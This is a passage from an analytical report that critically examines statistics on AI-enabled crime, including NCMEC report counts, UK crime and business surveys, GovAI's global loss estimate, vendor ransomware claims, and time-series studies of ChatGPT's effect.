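Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the misunderstanding arose. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.) The hotline's reporting form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for many reasons, such as when a user generated an image, when a user typed a request for one, or when the company found an old image in its training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025. The *New York Times* ran a headline saying that AI-generated abuse images were flooding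 the internet, and other news coverage and a US Senate press release repeated the idea.

Six months later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had compared its training data with a database of known images of real victims, and had deliberately set the matching threshold so low that many of the matches were false. Some of the reports therefore probably involved no abuse material. Amazon also said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack enough information to act on (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

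Some of the misuse is real. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material. Without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, about 400,000 AI-related reports remain for 2025, six times the 2024 total. More than 182,000 of them involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material, but only about 7,000 fall into NCMEC's category for users who generated or possessed it. In the largest category, with about 145,000 reports, users gave an AI system an existing abuse file without a text prompt. NCMEC could not determine AI's role in about another 133,000.

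The count also depends on who applies the label. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. Changes in the law can also affect counts in other categories. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC links to a 2024 law requiring companies to report it. The AI-related total could likewise fall without any drop in actual misuse if Amazon stops reporting so many false matches.

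### Surveys of people and businesses

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking a sample of the population whether they have been victims of crime, so they can count victims who would never contact the police.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people aged 16 and over face to face about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the survey, considers it a better guide to fraud trends than police records because changes in reporting to the police do not affect it. The survey leaves out businesses and people living in places such as care homes and student halls.

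The latest edition of *Crime in England and Wales*, from October 2026, covers interviews in the year to June. The ONS estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds, up 11% from the previous year. The increase came from fraud on bank and credit accounts, which rose 13% to 2.8 million. Computer misuse, which includes hacking into people's accounts, rose 23% to 817,000 incidents but was still 54% below its level in the year to March 2017, when the comparable figures begin.

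These estimates can change a lot from one year to the next. In the year to March 2025, the ONS found that fraud had risen by 31% and computer misuse had fallen by 32%. AI models were improving throughout, and it is hard to see why they would have sharply reduced hacking in one year and increased it in the next. Fraud has risen in both periods, which AI could explain, but so could the scam centres.

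The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the polling company Ipsos questioned businesses and charities between August and December 2025. The survey found that 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same as a year earlier and down from 50% the year before that. Many of these were phishing messages that did no damage. The share of businesses that were victims of a cybercrime, as the law defines it, went from 22% to 20% to 19% over the three surveys, which DSIT regards as roughly stable.

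| Measure | Previous year | Latest year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US complaints to the FBI | about 860,000 | 1,008,597 | up 17% |
| Losses in those complaints | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | up 26% |
| Frauds against people in England and Wales (ONS) | 4.1 million | 4.5 million | up 11% |
| Computer misuse against people in England and Wales (ONS) | 663,000 | 817,000 | up 23% |
| UK businesses with any breach or attack (DSIT) | 43% | 43% | none |
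| UK businesses hit by ransomware (DSIT) | 3% | 1% | down |

The survey of individuals moved in the same direction as the American complaints, but the survey of businesses did not. The difference was sharpest for ransomware, where complaints to the FBI rose by 14% in 2025 while the share of British businesses reporting an attack fell. Because the complaints and the surveys come from different countries, this comparison cannot show whether Americans suffered more crime or just reported more of it. The periods also differ, since each person in the Crime Survey describes the 12 months before the interview, so the latest figures reach back to the middle of 2024.

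The business survey could also miss an increase caused by AI. It mainly measures how many businesses had at least one incident, so a business that receives ten times as many phishing emails as last year still counts once. In follow-up interviews, businesses said that phishing had become easier for attackers and that they thought volumes were rising. Yet the share of businesses that had experienced phishing fell from 42% to 38% over two years. Both could be true if attackers are sending more messages to the same targets. Among businesses that suffered a cybercrime, the median number of cybercrimes in the year was three but the average was 19, so repeat attacks on a minority account for most of the total.

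Costs are even harder to measure. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. Most of the damage therefore falls on a few companies, and a survey may include hardly any of them. DSIT acknowledges that it struggles to measure these rare, expensive incidents. Surveys, like complaints, also miss attacks that victims haven't noticed.

### The GovAI baseline

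Putting a dollar figure on a 10% or 20% increase in cybercrime requires an estimate of total losses. In March 2026, after reviewing 27 estimates, Lukosiute and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI put the total at about $500 billion a year. They took seven of the estimates directly from their sources and calculated the other 20 from surveys, complaints, cryptocurrency payments and other data. Published estimates of the worldwide total had ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

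Some of the largest figures do not measure losses. In 2018, three RAND models gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what attacks could destroy, without considering how likely the attacks are. The second treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third assumes that all businesses in an industry lose the same share of revenue as the businesses in a database of unusually serious incidents. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the largest figure would be about 22% of the world economy.

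They also tried scaling up the FBI's figures. If victims report only 10% of losses, and losses elsewhere are proportional to GDP, the $16.6 billion reported in 2024 becomes:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

If victims report 90% of losses, the estimate is only $70 billion. The 10% reporting rate comes from a statement by a former head of IC3, and the basis for that statement is unclear. People with large losses may also be more likely to complain, in which case multiplying reported losses by ten overstates the total.

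Lukosiute and colleagues therefore based their own estimate mainly on surveys. The estimate includes money that criminals take, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on prevention. It leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as stolen trade secrets, damage to reputation and psychological trauma.

For businesses, they used the previous edition of the UK survey. It found that 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered some harm, and the worst incident cost those businesses £8,260 on average. Multiplied together and converted to dollars, this is about $726 per business. The researchers then tripled it to allow for other incidents in the same year, multiplied by the number of UK businesses with employees, added the public sector in proportion to its share of the economy, and scaled from the UK to the world by GDP:

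$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

They round this to $200 billion. The tripling is their own judgement. Fewer than 80 large businesses provided cost data, so including or missing one enormous company could change the average cost considerably.

For individuals, they used a 2020 survey in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime. The expected loss was $49 per person per year. Bank and card fraud accounted for $38 of that, although only about 1% of respondents, or roughly 100 people, had lost money to it. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted for inflation, divided by the share of cybercrime that the six kinds represent, and scaled up to the US adult population and then the world:

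$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

They print this calculation but give its result as $240 billion and use about $200 billion in the final total. The discrepancy in the share is larger. The calculation divides by 30%, but the table containing it lists the share as 14%, their figure for 2024. The share had fallen because other crimes, especially investment and cryptocurrency fraud, had grown so much. Dividing by 14% would give about $444 billion for individuals and raise the overall total to nearly $750 billion.

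The third and last part of the $500 billion is spending on defence. Market research firms put worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint and assumed half went on prevention, because they had already counted the cost of responding to attacks.

Their report gives a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the outline near the beginning gives a range of $200 billion to $550 billion. They never explain the narrower range, and the corrected share for individuals alone would push the total above it. The wider interval is better to use because they state it in their summary and derive it in their final estimate.

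### Detecting a 20% increase

A 20% increase would add $100 billion in losses, far above some thresholds for AI-related harm. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of $1 billion, or 0.2% of the baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that nobody could detect even the 20% increase in the totals, because the confidence interval is $900 billion wide. The narrower range is still $350 billion wide, so the conclusion would be much the same.

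Even with an interval as wide as $200 billion to $800 billion for total losses, an analyst could measure a change in losses accurately, because much of the uncertainty comes from multipliers that apply every year, such as the reporting rate. If real losses are always ten times reported losses, a 20% rise in real losses will appear as a 20% rise in reported ones.

The multipliers and inputs change over time. The share of cybercrime covered by the six kinds in the American survey fell from 30% to 14% in five years. In the UK business survey, the share of affected businesses that suffered harm rose from 16% to 19% in the latest edition, which DSIT does not regard as a real change. Using 19% in GovAI's formula, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise the business estimate by 19%, from $176 billion to $209 billion. Ordinary survey error in one input can therefore produce an increase almost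 as large as the AI effect an analyst is looking for.

Even an accurate measure of the increase in losses would not show how much losses would have grown without AI. If AI raised the losses reported to IC3 in 2025 by 20%, losses without it would have been $17.4 billion, 5% more than in 2024. If AI had no effect, the whole 26% increase had other causes. Both scenarios are plausible, because reported losses had grown by about a third the year before.

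If AI doubled losses within a year, the increase would probably stand out in both complaints and surveys. Spread over five years, the same doubling would add about 15% a year, less than the recent growth in reported losses.

Lukosiute and colleagues propose looking for more direct signs instead, such as AI-written code in malicious software and changes in the number of workers in scam centres. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether the combined evidence pointed to, say, a 20% increase in a given crime. This evidence would be better than a yearly total, but the panel would still have to use judgement to estimate the size of the increase.

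## Security companies' counts and customer surveys

Security companies record many attacks that are never reported to the police. Their products run on customers' computers and mail servers and send back data, called telemetry, on what they block. Some companies also count the victims that ransomware gangs name online, keep records of the break-ins they help clean up, or pay for surveys of IT managers. Many of the alarming percentages in news stories about AI and crime come from these sources.

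### How a security company arrives at a number

Telemetry describes the company's customers, who are not a random sample of possible victims. They can afford security products, and some bought one because of a recent attack. Small shops and clinics without such products are missing from the data, even if attacks on them succeed more often.

A security company's count also rises when it gains customers. A company with 10,000 customers who each face 100 attacks a month blocks 1 million attacks a month. If it signs up 5,000 similar customers, it blocks 1.5 million and can truthfully announce a 50% increase. Dividing by the number of customers removes this effect only if the new customers resemble the old ones. If the 5,000 new customers are instead banks that each face 250 attacks a month, the average rises from 100 to 150, although nobody is attacked more often than before.

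Software then identifies attacks using rules that engineers keep changing. A better rule for recognising phishing makes phishing appear to rise on the day it goes live. Rules for recognising AI-written messages cause more trouble, because when such messages are rare, even a fairly good detector can flag more human-written messages than AI-written ones. If 5% of a million phishing emails are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest, it flags 140,000 emails. The company would report that AI wrote 14% of phishing emails, but 95,000 of the flagged emails would be mistakes.

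A percentage can also be based on very few cases. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, attributes 23% of New Zealand's ransomware reports in 2022, or 15 reports, to the LockBit gang.

Leak sites, where gangs publish the names and stolen files of their victims, are a convenient but flawed way to count ransomware attacks. According to the same advisory, LockBit lists only victims who refuse to pay, sometimes months after the attack. Some listings are false or unproven. By early 2023, LockBit's sites had listed 1,653 alleged victims worldwide, fewer than the roughly 1,700 LockBit attacks the FBI had counted in the United States alone.

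A count from leak sites therefore rises when more victims refuse to pay. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey by a company that protects login systems, puts the share of victims who paid at 78% in 2024 and 59% in 2026. If every gang listed all its non-payers, 1,000 attacks in each year would have produced 220 names in 2024 and 410 in 2026, an 86% increase with no change in the number of attacks.

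The company that publishes the figures usually also sells the remedy. This affects which figures it publicises and how it presents them, though it doesn't make them false. Halcyon (2026), which sells protection against ransomware, surveyed 100 security leaders in the United States, and 90% rated their current products as sufficient or mostly sufficient. Halcyon called this a trap, because 49% had also suffered moderate to significant disruption from ransomware. Only 6%, or six people, thought AI had improved their own defences.

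### Why the data are still worth having

Security companies' data have advantages over police figures. The FBI publishes its annual totals months after the year ends, while an email filter can count attacks every hour. The filter also counts attacks on people who would never report them to the police.

Perhaps most usefully, telemetry includes failed attacks, on which Murray and colleagues had little data for their risk models. A company that filters email can count how many phishing messages it blocked, how many got through and how many of those led someone to click a link. If AI makes messages more persuasive, clicks per delivered message should rise. This rate would reflect misuse uplift much more closely than the number of messages blocked, though better targeting could raise it too.

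A company can also correct many of the biases by following the same customers from year to year and running new detection rules over stored data from earlier years. A constant undercount would then barely distort its growth rates, as with reported losses. A company that published such data would provide better evidence on trends than the FBI does, though not on what would have happened without AI.

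Company researchers who track criminal groups every day are also well placed to notice when a figure makes no sense, as they did in 2025 with one of the most widely repeated figures on AI and crime.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) concluded that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. A cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan business school released the working paper in April. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

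The researchers labelled eight gangs as AI users and counted every attack by those gangs, without examining individual attacks for signs of AI.

| Gang | Attacks | Source cited for the gang's use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
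| Cactus | 93 | Security company's post on stopping a Cactus attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Halcyon page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's research on "AI-powered ransomware" |

The total is 2,272 attacks out of 2,811, or 80.83%. (Elsewhere the paper swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta, which doesn't change the total.)

Even if every label were right, this would be the share of attacks by gangs that use AI, not the share of attacks that involve AI. The difference is especially large for a gang like LockBit, which rents its ransomware to criminal affiliates. According to CISA, these affiliates are numerous and unconnected, and their methods vary significantly. If one affiliate had asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, Siegel and colleagues' method would count all 815 LockBit attacks as AI-driven.

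The evidence for the labels is also poor. The four gangs with CISA advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. The LockBit advisory lists about 40 tools that affiliates have used, including file-compression software, remote-access programs and password stealers, none of which is an AI tool. The advisory dates from June 2023, so it cannot cover what LockBit did in 2024.

CISA's *#StopRansomware* advisory on RansomHub (2024) describes break-ins through phishing emails, known software flaws and password guessing, and lists no AI among the gang's tools. It dates the gang's start to February 2024, but Siegel and colleagues' table lists 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023. The gang had previously operated under other names, which may explain the discrepancy.

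The page cited for Akira has a title about experts warning that the gang was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. That prediction is not evidence about the gang's 314 attacks in 2024. FunkSec, which accounts for 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks, is the only gang whose source has a title linking its existing ransomware to AI.

Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware attacks, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 figures in their table of ten gangs. The 80.83% is therefore the share of those ten gangs' attacks carried out by eight of them. The other two, Play and Medusa, carried out 539 attacks between them, and all other ransomware gangs are missing. The table's heading also describes all ten gangs as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

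Applying the paper's method to the 2023 figures in that table gives 2,262 of 2,751 attacks, or 82%. By that measure, AI's share of ransomware fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, mainly because Medusa grew.

Much of the rest of the paper attributes ordinary criminal behaviour to AI. Siegel and colleagues say that LockBit encrypts files at night and on weekends because AI models choose the best moment, though people could choose those times without AI. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. They also cite a SlashNext press release about a 1,265% rise in phishing emails, but report it as a rise of over 1,000% in AI-generated phishing emails.

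Trade journalists then made a stronger claim. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had powered all 2,272 attacks and that criminals were using AI systems that could run whole ransomware campaigns on their own.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who called the paper "almost complete nonsense". He said it claimed without evidence that almost every major gang used AI, and that this was untrue of many gangs he monitored. He also pointed out that it treated Emotet, malware that he said had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said he had laughed at the title and even harder at the methodology.

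There was also a possible conflict of interest. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper names Safe Security as the employer of two authors, but discloses neither the board seats nor the funding. It also recommends AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, citing a post on Safe Security's blog.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". The school had promoted the finding in a blog post. According to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, the post's title stated that 80 percent of ransomware attacks now use AI. The post, by Church, is now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, with an editor's note about removing references to the paper.

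Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point is sensible, but if nobody can measure AI use in ransomware, the paper cannot show that it is increasing. The paper's own table points slightly toward a decrease.

The same method can also produce a rising trend. Several companies, including CrowdStrike, publish figures for growth in AI-enabled attacks. If a company labels gangs rather than individual attacks as AI-enabled, its count can grow because analysts learn more about the gangs. Suppose ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks a year, and analysts have caught three of them using AI by the end of one year and six by the end of the next. The count of "attacks by AI-enabled gangs" then doubles from 300 to 600, even if the gangs have changed nothing.

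### Asking ransomware victims about AI

By October 2026 a similar figure, from the latest Semperis survey, was in the news again (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, 2026). *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

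Semperis says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Its narrower figures are that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack and 44% said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems.

These two figures add up to exactly 84%, which may be a coincidence. But if Semperis added them to get its headline figure, more than half of the 84% is about AI as a target, and the figure for offenders' use of AI is 40%. A criminal who takes over a company's badly protected AI assistant has found a new weak point, and AI may well have made the damage worse. But he hasn't necessarily used any AI of his own, so this needn't be misuse uplift.

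The headline may also present a share of victims as a share of attacks. Pogorelec reports that 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If respondents answered yes when any of their attacks involved AI, the share of victims affected by AI would be higher than the share of attacks involving it. Suppose every attack was equally likely to involve AI. Then 84% of victims would be affected if each suffered two attacks and 60% of attacks involved AI, or if each suffered five and 31% did.

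It is also unclear how respondents could know whether an attacker used AI. An IT manager can see the email that an employee opened, the account that the intruder used and the files that the ransomware locked, but usually not whether the intruder wrote the email with a chatbot. Respondents may have had good evidence in some cases, such as a cloned voice on a recorded call, but it is hard to believe that victims could establish AI use in 84% of attacks.

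Even accurate answers about AI involvement wouldn't show whether AI helped attacks succeed, because the survey leaves out every attack that failed. If AI was involved in 84% of successful attacks and 84% of failed ones, it made no difference to the success rate. If it was involved in only 50% of the failed ones, attacks with AI succeeded more often, though perhaps only because more capable gangs use it.

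Semperis also has a commercial interest in its results, because it sells protection for the systems that manage logins and permissions. Its other main finding is that 87% of attacks compromised those systems, and it adds that only half of the victims had dedicated backups for them. Semperis (2025) described its previous sample as nearly 1,500 organisations, so some changes between the two editions may come from differences in who answered.

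Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) claims that 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed AI use made the attack more effective". This is a claim about uplift, so it depends on how effective the attack would have been without AI, which no victim could observe. The 65% figure therefore measures the opinion of people who work in security.

The survey had 953 respondents in 12 countries, according to クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026), a Japanese news report. About 70% of the Japanese companies surveyed had suffered a ransomware infection. The full sample therefore included companies that were not victims, so the 65% figure comes from fewer than 953 respondents.

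The respondents' reasons are plausible but weak evidence that AI made the attacks more effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports that 40% blamed a lure so convincing that the employee suspected nothing. AI can write such an email, but a careful criminal could always copy a real one. Many respondents were also judging a failure in their own area of work, and blaming an AI-assisted attacker is more comfortable than blaming a badly configured filter. Still, a quarter did mention misconfiguration or gaps in their security controls.

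Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, made a more restrained claim than his company's headline finding. He said that AI had not fundamentally changed ransomware but had "materially improved the attacks that lead to ransomware", such as phishing emails and password theft. That may be correct, but Proofpoint has a commercial interest in the claim because its main business is email security.

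### How the attacks began

Victims can better tell how an attacker got in than whether the attacker used AI, because the route often leaves traces in their logs. Sophos (2026), another security company, commissioned a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had been hit by ransomware in the previous year. The survey was not limited to Sophos customers.

According to the summary in SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), 26% of attacks started with malicious email and another 24% with phishing. Exploited software flaws had been the most common cause for three years, but their share dropped by 14 percentage points to 18%.

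The percentages in Proofpoint's survey are not comparable with Sophos's, because respondents must have been able to choose several answers. Malicious links were involved in 47% of attacks, malicious attachments in 46% and the theft of login details in 36%, which adds up to 129%. This follows Infosecurity Magazine's description of the 47% as attacks that involved a malicious link at some point. Proofpoint itself states that 47% of incidents began with such a link, which would support the importance of email even more strongly.

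The shift from software flaws to email is roughly what one would expect if AI mainly helped criminals write convincing messages. It doesn't fit the hacking benchmarks, on which models quickly got better at finding and exploiting flaws, so it is some evidence that offenders were not yet making much use of those abilities. That evidence is weakened by the survey's timing. Respondents answered between January and March 2026 about the previous 12 months, so most of their attacks happened before the strongest models described earlier existed.

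The Sophos percentages also can't show whether attacks through software flaws became less common. A fall from 32% to 18% could mean that the number of such attacks stayed at 32 while attacks by other routes pushed the total from 100 to 178. It could equally mean that the total stayed at 100 and companies became faster at fixing flaws, which cut the number of such attacks to 18.

Sophos also has records from 661 cases in which its own staff responded to an attack or monitored a customer's network. It reports that 67% of the root causes involved identity, meaning stolen or misused logins. In 59% of cases, multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, was missing where it was needed. Investigators' findings are better evidence about each attack than survey answers, but these cases are less representative because they come only from organisations that hired Sophos. The cases also suggest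 that many intruders got in through a gap that they could exploit without AI.

### Twice as many known flaws

Counts of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit, have risen faster than most crime figures. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase to AI.

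This total measures reported software flaws, not attacks. A flaw usually enters the lists because someone found and reported it, and AI has made looking for flaws much easier. Most of the flaws were already in the software. Finding them helps defenders if software makers fix them in time, so a doubling of the total could even be good for security.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit is more relevant to crime, and according to VulnCheck it has stayed at about 1.4%. If the total number of flaws doubled while that share held steady, attackers exploited about twice as many different flaws, for example 1,400 out of 100,000 instead of 700 out of 50,000.

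If AI had only helped defenders find flaws that attackers don't care about, the number of exploited flaws would have stayed at 700 and their share would have fallen to 0.7%. The share held steady, so the number of known exploited flaws must have risen at about the same rate as the total. That rise has several possible causes.

The most worrying explanation is that offenders are using AI to turn published flaws into working attacks more quickly and cheaply, which would be real misuse uplift. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench show that the best models can produce such attacks. However, it would be a coincidence if offenders' output had grown at almost exactly the same rate as the list of flaws.

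Attackers may instead choose from whichever flaws are published. If about 1.4% of flaws are in widely used software and easy to exploit, doubling the number of published flaws doubles attackers' good options, whether or not they use AI themselves. This explains the steady share more naturally. AI would still have contributed to the exploitation, but by helping people find flaws they meant to fix.

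The increase could also come from defenders discovering more. Attackers may have been exploiting some of these flaws for years before an AI system helped a defender find them. Finding such a flaw adds it to both the total and the exploited group, even without any new attack. Security companies may also have become better at noticing exploitation, perhaps by using AI themselves.

However, attackers may not exploit a flaw until long after its publication. If the 1.4% refers to flaws published in 2026, the final share for that year could be higher.

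None of these explanations implies that the number of victims doubled. Gangs can use one flaw against thousands of companies, and they keep using old flaws. CISA's list of flaws that RansomHub exploited in 2024 includes one from 2017. If attackers used 700 flaws against 20 victims each one year and 1,400 flaws against 10 victims each the next, there would be 14,000 victims in both years.

More detailed data on when flaws were published and first exploited could help decide between the explanations. If offenders are using AI to write attacks, the time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation should shrink, including for flaws that people found without AI. If attackers simply have more flaws to choose from, that time could stay the same while the number of exploited flaws grows. If defenders are only discovering old attacks, much of the exploitation should have begun before the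 flaws were published.

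## Studies that correlate AI progress with crime over time

Crime figures and AI benchmark scores are very closely correlated over time, but, as noted earlier, so are almost any two series that grow over the same years.

*Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014) retells an example of this problem that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. The correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the decline in church weddings did not cause the decline in deaths.

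Suppose one series rises by a each year and another rises by b, and each also has random noise that has nothing to do with the other. Their correlation is roughly:

r ≈ abV / √((a²V + σ₁²)(b²V + σ₂²))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the noise, and V is the variance of the dates, which grows with the length of the series. If the noise in each series is as large as one year's rise, r is about 0.80 after seven years and 0.97 after 20. More years of data therefore make a coincidence look more convincing, although more data usually help to expose one.

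Two unrelated series can appear related even if neither has a steady trend. Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. The standard significance test should find a false relationship 5% of the time, but it found one 76% of the time. The test treats each observation as independent evidence, but each value in a random walk mostly repeats the one before.

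The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. If AI progress drives crime, years with unusually large advances in AI should also have unusually large increases in crime, perhaps after a delay.

### Reported losses from 2019 to 2025

The table shows losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre alongside two invented benchmarks. Scores on both benchmarks rise from 10% to 80%, but they rise fastest in different years.

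| Year | Reported losses | Growth in losses | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | | 10% | 10% |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | 36% | 31% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | 51% | 39% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | 59% | 55% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | 70% | 67% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | 80% | 80% |

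Losses have a correlation of 0.97 with scores on benchmark A and 0.98 with scores on benchmark B. But the correlation between the yearly growth in losses and the yearly gain in points is almost exactly 1 for A and −0.98 for B. Correlating the levels therefore cannot show whether a benchmark's gains are larger or smaller in years when losses grow more.

A real measure of AI progress would have the same problem. METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially, so its logarithm rises by roughly equal steps. Any series that rises by exactly equal steps has a correlation of 0.99 with these losses, whether the horizon doubles every three months or every two years.

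Yearly changes are a better test, but there are only six of them, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual significance test. A moderate effect of AI would probably go unnoticed. A researcher who tried several benchmarks and delays would also have a good chance of finding a significant correlation by luck.

A simpler check is to compare how fast losses grew before and after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Losses rose by an average of 43% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the yearly increase in dollars went up from $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion. Someone could therefore use the dollar figures to blame AI or the percentages to defend it.

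Percentages are the better guide here because reported losses have compounded for decades. The FBI recorded losses of $17.8 million in 2001, and the annual total grew by an average of about 35% a year through 2022. Some of that growth came from people learning that the complaint centre existed. CyberScoop (2026) correctly reported that losses had risen almost 400% since 2020, but they multiplied by 2.5 in the two years to 2022 and only doubled in the three years after that.

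The years just before ChatGPT are also an unusual baseline. Complaints jumped by 69% in 2020, when the pandemic moved much of daily life online. In 2022, complaints fell by 5% while losses rose by 49%. The FBI attributed the higher losses to a near-tripling in reports of cryptocurrency investment fraud, according to KSL's *FBI says $10B lost to online fraud in 2022*.

Growth in losses might have slowed even more without AI, so the slowdown does not prove that AI is harmless. If losses would have grown by only 15% a year after 2022 without AI, they would have reached $15.7 billion in 2025, and AI would account for the other $5.2 billion, a quarter of the total. If growth would instead have continued at 43%, losses would have reached $30.3 billion, and AI would appear to have prevented $9.4 billion of crime. The second result is hard to believe, but it follows from the common assumption that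 the old trend would have continued.

### Luu and Samuel's break at ChatGPT's release

That assumption is also the basis of an interrupted time series, which fits a trend before and after a dated event and treats the break between them as the event's effect. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used this method to test whether malicious online activity increased when ChatGPT came out. Their equation is:

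Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ + β₂ × Interventionₜ + β₃ × Time after interventionₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the number of reports in week t. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly trend before the release. Interventionₜ is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the immediate jump. β₃ is the change in the weekly trend, and εₜ is the variation not explained by the equation.

Luu and Samuel applied the equation to two datasets. The first came from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses that send spam, attempt break-ins or cause other trouble. The site publishes only its latest 30 days of data, so they recovered older pages from the Internet Archive. They collected 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. The second contained 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023 on Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

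| Estimate | Reported addresses per week | Crypto-scam reports per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before release (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (β₂) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

The two jumps are increases of 24% and 76% over the earlier trends, which would have reached about 4.6 million addresses and 950 scam reports a week by the end of November. Both are highly statistically significant in the main analysis. Luu and Samuel conclude that the release of generative AI is associated with more cybercrime, but say readers should be cautious about inferring causation.

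They describe the change in slope for reported addresses, −16,670 per week, as trivial next to the jump of 1.12 million. But the change accumulates to about −800,000 over 48 weeks, so the estimated effect had shrunk by about 70% by the end of the data. The change in slope is not statistically significant, so the decline may not be real. Either way, the data are weak evidence of a lasting increase of 1.12 million.

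#### One date and no control series

Luu and Samuel note that a control series can help rule out other explanations, but they do not include one. A control here would be a kind of malicious activity that ChatGPT could not have affected. If that activity also jumped in the same week, something other than ChatGPT probably caused the increase.

They also report results for only one break date, which fell just after FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The exchange's collapse left many customers desperate to recover their money, which made them good targets for scammers, and it probably made other people more alert to crypto fraud.

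The equation cannot separate the effects of two events that close together. Suppose people filed 1,000 scam reports a week for 97 weeks, and then FTX's collapse permanently raised the number to 1,700. If ChatGPT came out three weeks later and had no effect, the fitted equation would still show a jump of 617 reports a week at ChatGPT's release, because the three high weeks before it would barely move a trend line fitted to 100 weeks.

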